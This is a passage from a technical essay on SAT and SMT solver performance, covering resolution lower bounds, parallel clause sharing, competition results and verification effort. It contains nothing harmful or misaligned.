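On some families, theory rules out anything better than exponential growth for a plain CDCL solver. The best-known example is the pigeonhole formula, with its n + 1 pigeons and n holes. For three pigeons and two holes, let pᵢⱼ mean that pigeon i is in hole j. The formula has nine clauses:

| Requirement | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Every pigeon has a hole | p₁₁ ∨ p₁₂, p₂₁ ∨ p₂₂, p₃₁ ∨ p₃₂ |
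| No two pigeons share hole 1 | ¬p₁₁ ∨ ¬p₂₁, ¬p₁₁ ∨ ¬p₃₁, ¬p₂₁ ∨ ¬p₃₁ |
| No two pigeons share hole 2 | ¬p₁₂ ∨ ¬p₂₂, ¬p₁₂ ∨ ¬p₃₂, ¬p₂₂ ∨ ¬p₃₂ |

This small case is easy. If the solver tries pigeon 1 in hole 1, propagation sends pigeons 2 and 3 to hole 2, where they clash. The solver learns the clause ¬p₁₁, so pigeon 1 must be in hole 2. Propagation then sends the other two to hole 1, where they clash again, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

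The difficulty appears as n grows. A CDCL solver derives each learned clause by resolution, which combines a clause containing x with one containing ¬x. When the solver reports "unsatisfiable", its run therefore contains a resolution proof, a chain of these steps from the original clauses to the empty clause. The run cannot be shorter than the shortest resolution proof, however well the solver chooses variables or times its restarts.

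Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of a pigeonhole formula's shortest resolution proof is not bounded by any polynomial in the formula's length. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) credits him with a bound exponential in n, but Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, attribute the exponential bounds to later authors who extended his method. A straightforward resolution proof has about 2ⁿ steps times a polynomial in n, and according to *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds*, Haken's result makes this almost the best possible.

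With 100 holes, the formula has 10,100 variables and about half a million clauses, which is not unusually large for a modern solver. But the straightforward proof needs more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. If solving time doubles with each added hole, a solver 1,024 times as fast can handle ten more holes. Growth can be steeper in practice. In the scrambling experiment by Brglez and colleagues, going from eight holes to ten multiplied Chaff's average time by about 28. At that rate, a 1,024-fold speed-up adds only about four holes.

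Similar bounds hold for other families, such as formulas that encode whether dominoes can cover a chessboard missing two opposite corners. Pigeonhole problems can also appear in engineering formulas, for example in a check of whether a design can send eleven messages over ten channels at once.

A solver can avoid the bound by going beyond resolution. Symmetry breaking adds clauses without deriving them by resolution, and propagation can then finish the proof. Extended resolution lets the solver define new variables, and Haken noted that pigeonhole formulas then have proofs of polynomial length.

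The new variables can describe a smaller version of the same problem. For three pigeons and two holes, remove pigeon 3 and hole 2. If pigeon 1 or 2 was in hole 2, move it to the hole that pigeon 3 has left. The new variables q₁ and q₂ state that pigeons 1 and 2 are in hole 1 after this move:

q₁ = p₁₁ ∨ (p₁₂ ∧ p₃₁), q₂ = p₂₁ ∨ (p₂₂ ∧ p₃₁)

The original clauses imply that q₁ and q₂ are both true, because each pigeon still has a hole, and also that they are not both true, because the move never puts two pigeons together. With more pigeons, the proof repeats this reduction until two pigeons and one hole remain, which takes n − 1 rounds, each with a polynomial number of steps.

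Solvers that reason with linear inequalities can find the contradiction by counting. Each of the n + 1 pigeons occupies at least one hole, so there are at least n + 1 placements, but each of the n holes contains at most one pigeon, so there are at most n.

These methods show that short proofs exist, but a solver still has to find them, and the clauses don't indicate which new variables to define. Finding a short proof is also a problem within resolution. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche showed that CDCL with restarts can match any resolution proof with at most a polynomial increase in length, provided it always makes the right decisions. Zhang and colleagues point out that this result doesn't guarantee a short run when a short proof exists.

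Lower bounds of this kind apply only to unsatisfiable formulas. *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019) notes that on a satisfiable formula it is very hard to rule out that a solver goes straight to a satisfying assignment. This restriction does little to help verification, which proves a design correct by showing that a formula is unsatisfiable.

### The exponential time hypothesis

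Haken's theorem concerns one method of reasoning, while the exponential time hypothesis is a conjecture about all algorithms. It states that, for some fixed δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every formula with n variables and at most three literals per clause in 2^(δn) time. A stronger version puts the worst-case time for clauses of any length at roughly 2ⁿ, and Buss and Nordström write that many theoreticians tend to believe it.

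If the hypothesis is true, no future algorithm can solve every formula in subexponential time. A 1,024-fold speed-up would then add at most about 10/δ variables to the largest formulas that a solver is guaranteed to finish within a given time limit.

The hypothesis concerns only the hardest formulas of each size, so it implies very little about the formulas that engineers write. Even if it is true, some solver could take linear time on every formula that comes from a real chip. The hypothesis also does not imply that pigeonhole formulas are hard, because a program that recognises them can solve them by comparing the number of pigeons with the number of holes. Buss and Nordström note that solvers often run in close to linear time on instances with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables, but that even the best solvers cannot solve some formulas with a few hundred variables.

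### Why many industrial formulas are easy

Industrial formulas are commonly thought to have hidden structure that CDCL solvers exploit without explicitly detecting it. Researchers have proposed several measures of this structure.

A strong backdoor is a set of variables such that, whatever values they take, unit propagation alone settles the rest of the formula. If a formula with a million variables has a strong backdoor of 20, and the solver is given those 20, it needs at most 2²⁰, or about a million, rounds of propagation. A weak backdoor needs only one choice of values that leads to a satisfying assignment, so only satisfiable formulas have weak backdoors.

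Other measures use a graph in which lines join variables that occur in the same clause. Treewidth measures how far this graph is from being a tree. Some algorithms take time exponential in the treewidth but linear in the size of the formula. A graph has good community structure if its variables fall into groups with many lines inside each group and few between them.

In *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) tested how well such measures predict the running time of the 2016 competition winner on about 7,000 formulas. The table gives R², the fraction of the variation in the logarithm of the running time that each measure accounts for. Every row except the last also uses the number of variables and clauses. "Crafted" formulas mostly encode mathematical puzzles, and "Agile" formulas all come from one program-testing tool.

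| Measure | Application | Crafted | Agile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Treewidth | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Community structure | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Weak backdoors | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Backdoors with learning and restarts | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Best combination of five measures | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

No single measure predicts solving time well on the application formulas, which come from many industrial sources. On the Agile formulas, size alone predicts it nearly as well as anything else, probably because those formulas all come from the same tool. The rows are not strictly comparable, because many measures are so hard to compute that each row covers a different subset of formulas. Zulkoski and colleagues could compute weak backdoors for only 306 of the 1,238 application formulas. They derived the backdoors with learning and restarts from a solver's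 own run, so those backdoors cannot be used to predict how long that run will take.

Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, obtained a much higher R², 0.83, by measuring how communities divide into smaller communities. They reasoned that people design systems as modules within modules and that formulas inherit this pattern. Their 10,869 formulas included random and crafted ones as well as formulas from verification and cryptography, and their measures could identify a formula's type with about 99 per cent accuracy. Part of the high score may therefore come from distinguishing these types, which is easier than predicting which of two industrial formulas will take longer to solve.

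A correlation also does not establish how hard a particular formula will be to solve. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that SAT remains NP-hard even on formulas with good community structure.

The circuits that Zhang and colleagues studied allow a sharper test, since they come from one source but their solving times grow at very different rates. Measures of community structure were high both for families whose solving time grows linearly and for those whose solving time grows exponentially. Treewidth does not distinguish them either, because a formula from bounded model checking is a chain of similar blocks, one for each step, and its treewidth stays small as the chain grows. An algorithm that exploits treewidth would take linear time on all of the families, but CDCL takes exponential time on 148 of them.

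Zhang and colleagues instead favour an explanation based on what the solver learns. After working through the blocks up to step 7, a solver may need only a short summary of them, such as "the counter is at most 7", to analyse step 8. They call a sequence of such summaries, each written as clauses, a proofdoor. If the summaries stay small and a few further conditions hold, the formula has a short resolution proof.

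For linear families, the summaries usually stayed small, and CaDiCaL usually learned clauses with the same effect, in the right order. In one test, among the families for which the check finished, CaDiCaL did this for 102 of 133 linear families but only 7 of 18 exponential ones. The check ran out of time on another 109 linear and 53 exponential families, so the evidence on hard formulas is limited.

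Variable order also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled formulas from the linear families, average solving time rose by 738 per cent, and the summaries for some families began to grow exponentially. Whether a family is easy to solve therefore depends partly on how an engineer writes its formulas.

Proofdoors do not yet help predict running times, because finding a small one is itself NP-hard. For now, to judge what a faster solver would achieve, an engineer can time a few small versions of a problem and see how the time grows.

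### Many solvers on one formula

Fichte and colleagues recount that during the 2000s, the speed of single processor cores began to level off and parallel computing became more common. The leading approach in SAT solving is now clause sharing, in which many CDCL solvers work on the same formula and exchange some of the clauses they learn. A learned clause follows from the formula, so the other solvers can safely add it. When one solver finds an answer, they can all stop.

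Exchanging every clause would overwhelm both the network and the solvers. HordeSat, a system from 2015, collected clauses in fixed-size containers and sent them to every solver, but the containers often held duplicates or empty space. Schreiber and Sanders overhauled this design in *MallobSat* (2024). *Scalable SAT Solving in the Cloud* (2022) describes an earlier version of their system. Each exchange merges the clauses into one list and cuts it off at a strict limit. The shortest clauses come first because they rule out more assignments. Filters record which clauses the solvers have already shared so that the system does not send them again. At regular intervals, the filters delete a random half of these records so that solvers can share those clauses again.

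Parallel solvers traditionally gave each core a different configuration so that one might suit the formula. According to SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), MallobSat has largely dropped this approach. Its CDCL solvers now differ only in their random seeds and in the values they first try for each variable, and a few other cores run local search. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kissat and Satsuma now simplify the formula while the search runs on the original. The system then gradually moves its processors to the simplified formula.

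Haken's bound still applies when solvers only share clauses, because together they still produce a resolution proof. Using p cores can increase the number of steps per second by at most a factor of p. If the proof for a pigeonhole formula with n holes takes about 2ⁿ steps, 800 perfectly efficient cores could handle about ten more holes than one core in the same time, a far smaller gain than breaking the symmetry first would give.

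### The 2026 tracks and published speed-ups

The 2026 SAT Competition had separate tracks for one core, one machine with 32 cores, and 800 cores in the cloud. The computing time allowed for each instance, in core-seconds, is the number of cores multiplied by the time limit. The results come from SAtRes, the group that develops Mallob.

| Track | Cores | Time limit | Core-seconds allowed | Solved by winner |
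|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 s | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 s | 32,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 s | 160,000 | 301 |

The cloud track allowed 32 times as much computing as the main track, and its winner solved 25 more instances, or about 9 per cent more. It allowed five times as much computing as the parallel track, and its winner solved one more instance. The additional cores mostly saved waiting time, since the cloud winner solved more instances with 200 seconds on 800 cores than the main-track winner did with 83 minutes on one.

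Several other differences affect these counts. The main-track winner combined Satsuma with a single Kissat solver. A version of MallobSat won the other two tracks, and it was the only qualified entrant in the cloud track. Under the SAT Competition rules, each parallel solver ran alone on an Amazon machine with 256 GB of memory, eight times as much as a main-track solver had. It is unclear whether the tracks used the same instances, although SAtRes compares the totals directly.

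Main-track solvers also had to certify their "unsatisfiable" answers, while parallel solvers only had to show a satisfying assignment when they claimed one existed. SAtRes entered another version of MallobSat that checks its reasoning as it runs, with CaDiCaL in place of Kissat, and reports that this version performed significantly worse. For an engineer who needs a certificate, parallel solving therefore currently performs worse than the faster version's results suggest. In 2026, members of the group presented a proof format that lets many machines write and check a proof together, which may narrow the gap.

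Speed-up, the time on one core divided by the time on many, measures the benefit of extra cores more directly. Ideally, it would equal the number of cores. Schreiber and Sanders report that HordeSat's median speed-up on 2,048 cores was 13, or 0.6 per cent of the ideal, though it scaled better on difficult instances. In published measurements of newer clause-sharing solvers, the mean speed-up was 7.2 on 24 cores and 44 on 3,072, so 128 times as many cores gave about six times the speed-up. These means are not directly comparable with HordeSat's median, because a few very large speed-ups can raise a mean considerably. Efficiency is low partly because the solvers duplicate much of each other's work.

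By the earlier size calculation, a 44-fold speed-up raises the feasible n by about 55 if time grows as 2^(n/10), and multiplies it by about 3.5 if time grows as n³. If all 3,072 cores were perfectly efficient, the feasible n would rise by 116 in the first case and be multiplied by 14.5 in the second.

Many cores are more useful when a project has many separate formulas, as verification projects often do. Each core can then work on its own formula without communicating with the others, so twice as many cores finish nearly twice as many formulas in the same time. An organisation can verify more in a day, but the hardest formula still takes just as long to solve.

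### The Pythagorean triples proof

Some single problems divide well enough to occupy a large cluster. One, for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize, is whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a whole Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, where a² + b² = c². Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that they cannot in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*.

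The encoding has a variable xₖ for each number k, which is true if k belongs to the first group. Each triple gives two clauses that stop all three of its numbers from landing in the same group. For 3, 4 and 5, the clauses are x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅ and ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that the formula for the numbers up to 7,824 is satisfiable, but the one for the numbers up to 7,825 is not. A valid division of all the whole numbers would also validly divide the first 7,825, so no such division exists.

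The method, cube-and-conquer, uses two kinds of solver. A "look-ahead" solver tests the effect of different variables before choosing one, and splits the formula into a very large number of smaller ones by fixing some variables in every possible way. CDCL solvers then work on the smaller formulas separately. The computation took about two days on 800 cores, which is roughly 138 million core-seconds, or more than four years on a single core. This is over 800 times the limit per instance in the 2026 cloud track.

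The proof filled almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues checked it with a program and published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof. They also developed look-ahead heuristics to split this particular problem, which were important in making the task feasible. An engineer who runs an arbitrary verification formula on 800 cores cannot count on splitting it equally well.

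## SMT solvers and whether the SAT trend carries over

Most software verifiers send their queries to an SMT solver. Because an SMT solver combines a SAT solver with separate methods for each kind of data, its performance can improve or stall for reasons unrelated to SAT.

### Two designs, one formula

Take two whole numbers, x and y, and three statements about them:

- A: y = x + 1
- B: x + y = 6
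- C: y = 4

The formula requires A to be true and at least one of B and C to be true.

In the lazy design, which Rushby's example of x ≤ y and x < y + 1 followed, the SAT solver works only with the letters. Suppose it sets A and B to true and C to false. A theory solver, a procedure for one kind of data, then checks whether any whole numbers fit. Combining A and B gives 2x + 1 = 6, so x would have to be 2.5. The theory solver can rule out whole numbers by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at most 2, then x + y is at most 5. If x is at least 3, then x + y is at least 7. Neither case allows 6, so the theory solver returns the clause ¬A ∨ ¬B. The SAT solver must now set B to false and C to true, and x = 3 and y = 4 fit this assignment. If C had been x + y = 8, the theory solver would have rejected this assignment too, and the formula would have been unsatisfiable.

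A theory solver can also act before the assignment is complete. Once A and C are true, x + y must be 7, so the theory solver can immediately infer that B is false and pass that to the SAT solver. *6 Years of SMT-COMP*, a history of the annual SMT solver contest by Barrett, Deters and colleagues, reports that this technique, called theory propagation, improved performance on several kinds of problem. It classes 26 of the 35 solvers that entered between 2005 and 2010 as lazy.

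The eager design translates the whole formula into clauses and calls a SAT solver once. It suits bit-vectors (fixed-width integers). Suppose x and y have three bits each, with x₀ and y₀ the lowest. Adding 1 always flips the lowest bit, so A requires x₀ and y₀ to differ:

(x₀ ∨ y₀), (¬x₀ ∨ ¬y₀)

Since 6 is even, B requires them to be equal:

(¬B ∨ ¬x₀ ∨ y₀), (¬B ∨ x₀ ∨ ¬y₀)

Resolving these four clauses gives ¬B, so the SAT solver finds the same contradiction from the bits alone that the theory solver found by arithmetic. Further clauses encode the higher bits. C sets y to 100 in binary, which forces x to be 011, or 3.

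The two versions differ slightly in meaning. Three-bit numbers wrap around after 7, so x = 7 and y = 0 satisfy A, which is impossible for ordinary integers. The translation can also become very large. Adding two 64-bit numbers takes 64 one-bit adders, but multiplying them takes about 2,000 one-bit products, even if the solver keeps only the lowest 64 bits of the result.

### Decidable and undecidable theories

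A theory is decidable if some algorithm always gives the right answer to every query in finite time. SAT is decidable because a solver could in principle try every assignment. Some theories are undecidable, so no solver can answer every query in them, however fast it is. Whether a theory is decidable often depends on whether its formulas can use the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists".

| Theory | Without quantifiers | With quantifiers |
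|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic, integers or reals | Decidable | Decidable |
| Nonlinear arithmetic, reals | Decidable | Decidable |
| Nonlinear arithmetic, integers | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Bit-vectors | Decidable | Decidable |
| Equality with uninterpreted functions | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Arrays | Decidable | Undecidable in general |

Arithmetic is linear if the formula never multiplies one variable by another. The solver's only built-in rule for an uninterpreted function is that equal inputs give equal outputs.

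Nonlinear integer arithmetic is undecidable because no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970. An algorithm exists for the reals, but its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially. Bit-vector formulas with quantifiers are decidable because each variable has finitely many values, although "for all x" over a single 64-bit variable covers about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases.

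Software verification needs quantifiers for statements such as "every element of this array is positive". Solvers often handle them with E-matching, which looks for useful special cases. Suppose a query contains the rule "for all n, f(n) > n" and the fact f(7) = 5. The solver searches for terms of the form f(…), finds f(7) and adds f(7) > 7, which contradicts the fact. The pattern it searches for is called a trigger. The solver may miss the case it needs and return "unknown" if the trigger is too narrow, or run forever if it is too broad. For example, if the rule is "for all n, f(f(n)) > f(n)" and the trigger is f(n), matching f(7) adds the term f(f(7)), which also matches the trigger and adds another term, and this repeats forever.

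### How SMT-COMP works

Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026) set out the current competition rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*. In the main event, the Single Query Track, a solver gets one formula at a time and answers "sat", "unsat" or "unknown". The Incremental Track simulates a verification tool by sending the solver a series of related queries. In other tracks, the solver must produce a satisfying assignment or a small unsatisfiable subset of the formula. An experimental Parallel Track uses 400 instances that should take a long time to solve. The limit is 20 minutes per instance.

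Each track has divisions for different combinations of theories, and each division contains one or more logics. The name of a logic shows what it includes: A for arrays, UF for uninterpreted functions, BV for bit-vectors, and L or N for linear or nonlinear arithmetic, followed by I for integers, R for reals, or both. QF at the front means "quantifier-free".

The organisers rank solvers within a division by fewest wrong answers, then by most instances solved, and then by time. Speed therefore can't outweigh an extra solved instance, though it can under PAR-2. In the overall ranking, a solver with no errors in a division scores the square of the fraction it solved, and a solver with any error there scores −2. The organisers multiply each score by the logarithm (base 10) of the division's size. In a division of 1,000 instances, a solver that solves half without errors scores 0.75 points, and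 a solver that gives even one wrong answer scores −6.

The organisers remove any instance that every solver in the 2018 to 2024 competitions finished in under a second. From a logic with more than 1,000 instances, they select 500 plus a tenth of the number above 1,000. They also scramble each file slightly to stop solvers from recognising it, which today's SAT Competition does not do.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

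SMT-COMP's *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025) and the matching pages for *ABV*, *AUFBV*, *AUFNIRA*, *ANIA*, *Equality*, *QF_Equality* and *QF_Equality_LinearArith* show how much success depends on the theory. The table lists the sequential winners.

| Division or logic | Quantifiers | Winner | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QF_Equality | No | Yices2 | 3,821 of 3,821 | 100% |
| QF_Equality_LinearArith | No | SMTInterpol | 1,798 of 1,936 | 93% |
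| BV | Yes | cvc5 | 952 of 1,040 | 92% |
| AUFBV | Yes | Bitwuzla | 528 of 761 | 69% |
| ABV | Yes | cvc5 | 1,315 of 2,487 | 53% |
| Equality | Yes | cvc5 | 1,714 of 4,426 | 39% |
| AUFNIRA | Yes | cvc5 | 53 of 300 | 18% |
| ANIA | Yes | SMTInterpol | 9 of 78 | 12% |

Yices2 needed less than half a second of processor time on average for the quantifier-free equality instances, while the best solver failed on most of the equality instances with quantifiers. The two logics at the bottom combine quantifiers with nonlinear integer arithmetic. But decidability alone does not predict the results. The winner failed on almost half of the ABV instances, even though ABV is decidable because arrays of bit-vectors also have finitely many values. No single solver dominates, either. Bitwuzla solved 528 AUFBV instances to cvc5's 214, but 215 ABV instances to cvc5's 1,315.

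These percentages apply only to the selected instances. In 2015, CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, solved 1,029 of 1,050 AUFNIRA instances, according to SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the AUFNIRA division*. The theory was just as undecidable then, so the low score in 2025 is probably due mainly to the removal of easy instances.

The 2025 results also record how many instances each solver finished within 24 seconds, a fiftieth of the full limit. This gives a rough idea of what a solver 50 times as fast would achieve.

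| Logic | Solver | Solved in 24 s | Solved in 1,200 s | Failures | Of which timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BV | cvc5 | 689 | 952 | 88 | 80 |
| BV | YicesQS | 842 | 886 | 154 | 144 |
| ABV | cvc5 | 713 | 1,315 | 1,172 | 448 |
| ABV | UltimateEliminator+MathSAT | 365 | 365 | 2,122 | 1 |
| AUFNIRA | cvc5 | 33 | 53 | 247 | 245 |

Raising the time limit fiftyfold nearly doubled cvc5's result on ABV but improved YicesQS's result on BV by only 5 per cent. It did not improve UltimateEliminator+MathSAT's result on ABV, where all but one of the failures ended before the time limit. Most of cvc5's failures on ABV also ended before the limit. A faster version of the same program would probably just give up sooner on these instances. Solving them requires a better method, such as a better way to choose special cases for the quantifiers.

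In 2026, progress in parallel SAT solving carried over to part of SMT. Bitwuzllob, which combines the SMT solver Bitwuzla with the parallel SAT system Mallob, won the quantifier-free bit-vector division of the Parallel Track "by a wide margin", according to SAtRes, whose members helped build it. It was the only division Bitwuzllob entered that had enough competitors. It is also the division where translation into clauses works best, so the result provides little evidence about arithmetic or quantifiers.

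### Evidence over time

No published experiment appears to have run the SMT competition winners from 2005 to the present on the same machines and instances, the way the SAT Museum did for SAT solvers. The closest is a smaller test by Barrett and colleagues, who ran the 2005 to 2010 winners in one logic, quantifier-free linear real arithmetic (QF_LRA), on 202 instances from the 2009 competition with a 30-minute time limit.

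| Year won | Solver | Solved | Total time for solved instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Simplics | 166 | 10,121 s |
| 2006 | Yices 1.0 | 183 | 2,555 s |
| 2007 | Yices 1.0.10 | 183 | 2,590 s |
| 2008 | Yices 2 prototype | 186 | 4,587 s |
| 2009 | Yices 2 prototype | 185 | 3,311 s |
| 2010 | MathSAT 5 | 185 | 4,568 s |

Nearly all the improvement came in 2006. Barrett and colleagues credit a new algorithm for linear arithmetic, based on the simplex method, which most other solvers later adopted. Leonardo de Moura, one of those colleagues, co-invented the algorithm. His team had also reworked the SAT solver inside Yices for that release, so the rerun cannot isolate the algorithm's effect. The years after 2006 offer a better comparison. In the SAT Museum, the 2008 version of MiniSat solved 43 more instances from the 2022 set than the 2006 version, while the QF_LRA winners gained three instances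 over the same two years. Few unsolved QF_LRA instances remained, so the count may understate progress, and the 2009 solver finished many of the easier instances much faster than the 2008 winner had.

Barrett and colleagues describe a similar pattern elsewhere. The developers of one solver introduce a key idea for one theory, other developers copy it, and progress on that theory slows while they turn to another. Z3 made a large advance on quantified formulas in 2007 with faster E-matching, Boolector on bit-vectors in 2008, and MathSAT on linear integer arithmetic in 2010. Barrett and colleagues conclude that SMT improvements are "mostly theory-specific".

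In 2013 the organisers replaced the competition with an evaluation, which was a much larger experiment. *SMT-EVAL 2013 data release* (Stump, 2013) reports that 45 current and historic solvers ran on every instance in the standard library, a total of 1,663,478 runs. The evaluation was larger in scope than the original SAT Museum, but it can't cover anything later than 2013. In their analysis, *The 2013 Evaluation of SMT-COMP and SMT-LIB*, Cok, Stump and Weber (2015) found that competition results were "quite sensitive to randomness" and that the field most needed better benchmarks.

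Schurr, Bobot and colleagues (2026) have since collected the results of all the competitions, and of the 2013 evaluation, in one database, described in *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library*. They recovered the public results for 2007 to 2012 from a backup after those were lost in a server move. They write that they "cannot compute a performance ranking" because the computers and the instances changed over the years. However, their records show the same generation of hardware from 2013 to 2023, so someone could compare times from those years on instances that the competition reused.

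Schurr and colleagues instead measured how similar solvers are. They compared the proportions between each solver's running times, which stay the same when a faster computer shortens every time by the same factor. On floating-point formulas, Bitwuzla's proportions changed abruptly in one year, which they attribute to a new procedure for bit-vectors. This fits the older pattern of jumps from theory-specific ideas. On formulas with quantifiers and uninterpreted functions (UF), the solvers behave much alike and have changed little. Schurr and colleagues suggest that the solvers use similar techniques or that the instances are too easy to tell them apart. The 2025 results make the second explanation doubtful. The Equality division had 2,857 UF instances and 1,569 that also involved other data types. cvc5 failed on 2,712 instances in total, so at least 1,143 of its failures were on UF instances.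 Instances that no solver can handle may also hide differences between solvers.

The library also cannot show whether solvers now handle larger problems. It contains 495,180 benchmarks, but new ones are not clearly getting larger, and relatively few remain unsolved. Schurr and colleagues suspect that contributors hesitate to submit difficult benchmarks.

### How much depends on the SAT solver

If an SMT solver spends nine-tenths of its time in its SAT solver, making the SAT solver 1,024 times as fast makes the whole program only about ten times as fast, because the other tenth takes as long as before. If the SAT solver accounts for half the time, the program becomes about twice as fast. The share varies from formula to formula. In the eager design, the SAT solver can take nearly all of the time, while in the lazy design, running theory solvers and handling quantifiers may take most of it.

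The early competitions provide indirect evidence. Barrett and colleagues list 35 entrants from 2005 to 2010, of which 14 used MiniSat and 13 used their own SAT solver. Access to a good SAT solver was therefore common and does not explain why a particular entrant won. For example, MathSAT's advance on integer arithmetic in 2010 came from new integer techniques on top of a customised MiniSat.

SAT progress carries over most directly to bit-vectors, as Dutertre's comparison of MiniSat with newer solvers showed. The results of Kochemazov and colleagues on incremental solving are a reason for caution about lazy SMT solvers, which also keep adding clauses during a search.

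### Harmless changes that break proofs

Renaming a variable or reordering two definitions can make a proof that took two seconds time out, because the solver makes different decisions on the new form, as it does with scrambled SAT formulas. Quantifiers can magnify the effect, because one early choice determines which terms appear and therefore which special cases the solver adds next. Brummayer, Oe and Stump studied how SAT and SMT solvers respond to such changes and proposed reusing facts learned from the original query to make solvers more predictable.

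Mariposa, a tool that Yi Zhou and colleagues presented in 2023, measures this instability. It makes variants of a query by renaming symbols, shuffling statements and changing the solver's random seed. A query is stable if the solver reliably proves the variants, unsolvable if it reliably fails, and unstable if success depends on the variant.

*Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) applied Mariposa to projects written with Verus, a verifier for Rust. In IronKV, a key-value store, none of the 363 queries was unstable. In Splinter, another storage project, 5 of 1,472 (0.34 per cent) were. The number of unstable queries rose to 21 in a "minimized" version of Splinter, presumably one with unneeded proof steps removed. In most projects, instability also rose slightly when the verifier automatically gave the solver more background facts. These figures are probably close to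 a best case, since Verus programs tend to be more stable than programs written with similar tools, according to the paper.

Even a small share of unstable queries matters, because a project is verified only if every query succeeds. Suppose each unstable query has a 10 per cent chance of failing after a harmless edit, independently of the others. With five such queries, at least one fails after 41 per cent of edits, and with 21, at least one fails after 89 per cent. An engineer must then repair the failed proof even though nothing is wrong with the program.

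Later work tries to remove the causes of instability. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues proposed deleting irrelevant facts from queries, and in 2025 they proposed a tool for diagnosing unstable queries. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) proposes converting queries to a standard form, so that harmless variants reach the solver in the same form. A faster solver helps if the changed query takes only a few times longer than before, but not if the change sends the solver into an endless series of special cases.

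### Wrong answers

SMT solvers are large programs and sometimes give wrong answers. Barrett and colleagues put the typical size at 40,000 to 60,000 lines of code, and one solver, CVC3, had over 130,000. In 2009 Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere tested solvers by fuzzing, or feeding them large numbers of randomly generated formulas. Six well-known solvers gave incorrect answers on bit-vector formulas. The following year the competition organisers added a few randomly generated formulas to every division to encourage developers to fuzz their solvers.

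The first SMT-COMP deducted eight points for a false "unsat", the more dangerous error for verification, but only four for a false "sat". Later competitions deducted eight for either. From 2006 to 2008 they also disqualified any solver with more than three wrong answers in a division, but the organisers dropped that rule because it seemed to discourage newcomers.

No solver has a recorded error in the 2025 results for BV, ABV or AUFNIRA, but the Single Query Track has limited means of finding errors and does not require proof certificates. If an instance has no known answer, the rules of Winterer and colleagues count a solver's answer as correct unless another solver with no errors in the division contradicts it. If one does, the instance is dropped. On ABV, cvc5 solved 1,315 instances and the other three solvers together solved at most 936. At least 379 of cvc5's answers therefore could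 not be compared with another solver's. Some of those instances may have had a known answer, but for the rest the result depends on cvc5 alone.

Dominik Winterer, who chaired the 2026 competition, discloses in its rules that he has been running large-scale testing campaigns to find such errors. Fuzzing can expose errors but cannot show that none remain. Proof certificates could confirm individual "unsat" answers, but Barrett and colleagues noted that SMT solvers lacked a common proof format, which is harder to design for many theories than for clauses alone.

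## Where the effort goes in verifying ordinary software

The argument from solver progress assumes that solver speed limits verification. This is simplest to test on software without learned components. In the cases below, a faster solver would sometimes help, but most of the human effort goes into proofs, system models and specifications.

### One loop, two methods

The following program should double a number n by counting down from it:

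```
requires n >= 0
x = n
y = 0
while x > 0:
    x = x - 1
    y = y + 2
ensures y == 2 * n
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines form a contract. The caller must guarantee the precondition in the `requires` line, and the program must then guarantee the postcondition in the `ensures` line.

Bounded model checking makes k copies of the loop body and gives each its own variables, so the first pass becomes x₁ = x₀ − 1 and y₁ = y₀ + 2. The engineer supplies only the contract and k. With k = 2, the solver checks whether the loop can end within two passes with y different from 2n. It cannot, which proves the program correct for n = 0, 1 and 2. With k = 20, the proof covers every n up to 20, but a 32-bit n can exceed two billion. Even if solving time grows only in proportion to k, a solver 1,024 times as fast could check only 20,480 passes in the time now needed for 20.

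k-induction, which can sometimes extend such a result to runs of any length, fails here for every k. The solver can choose a starting state with x = k and y = 1. For k − 1 passes nothing goes wrong, because the loop is still running, and the next pass ends it with an odd value of y. The program never reaches that starting state, but the query does not exclude it.

Deductive verification excludes it with a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and remains true after every pass. A suitable invariant here is "y + 2x = 2n and x ≥ 0". The verifier turns the program into three proof obligations and sends the solver one query for each:

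| Stage | What the solver may assume | What it must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Start | n ≥ 0, x = n, y = 0 | y + 2x = 2n and x ≥ 0 |
| One pass | y + 2x = 2n, x > 0 | (y + 2) + 2(x − 1) = 2n and x − 1 ≥ 0 |
| End | y + 2x = 2n, x ≥ 0, x is not above 0 | y = 2n |

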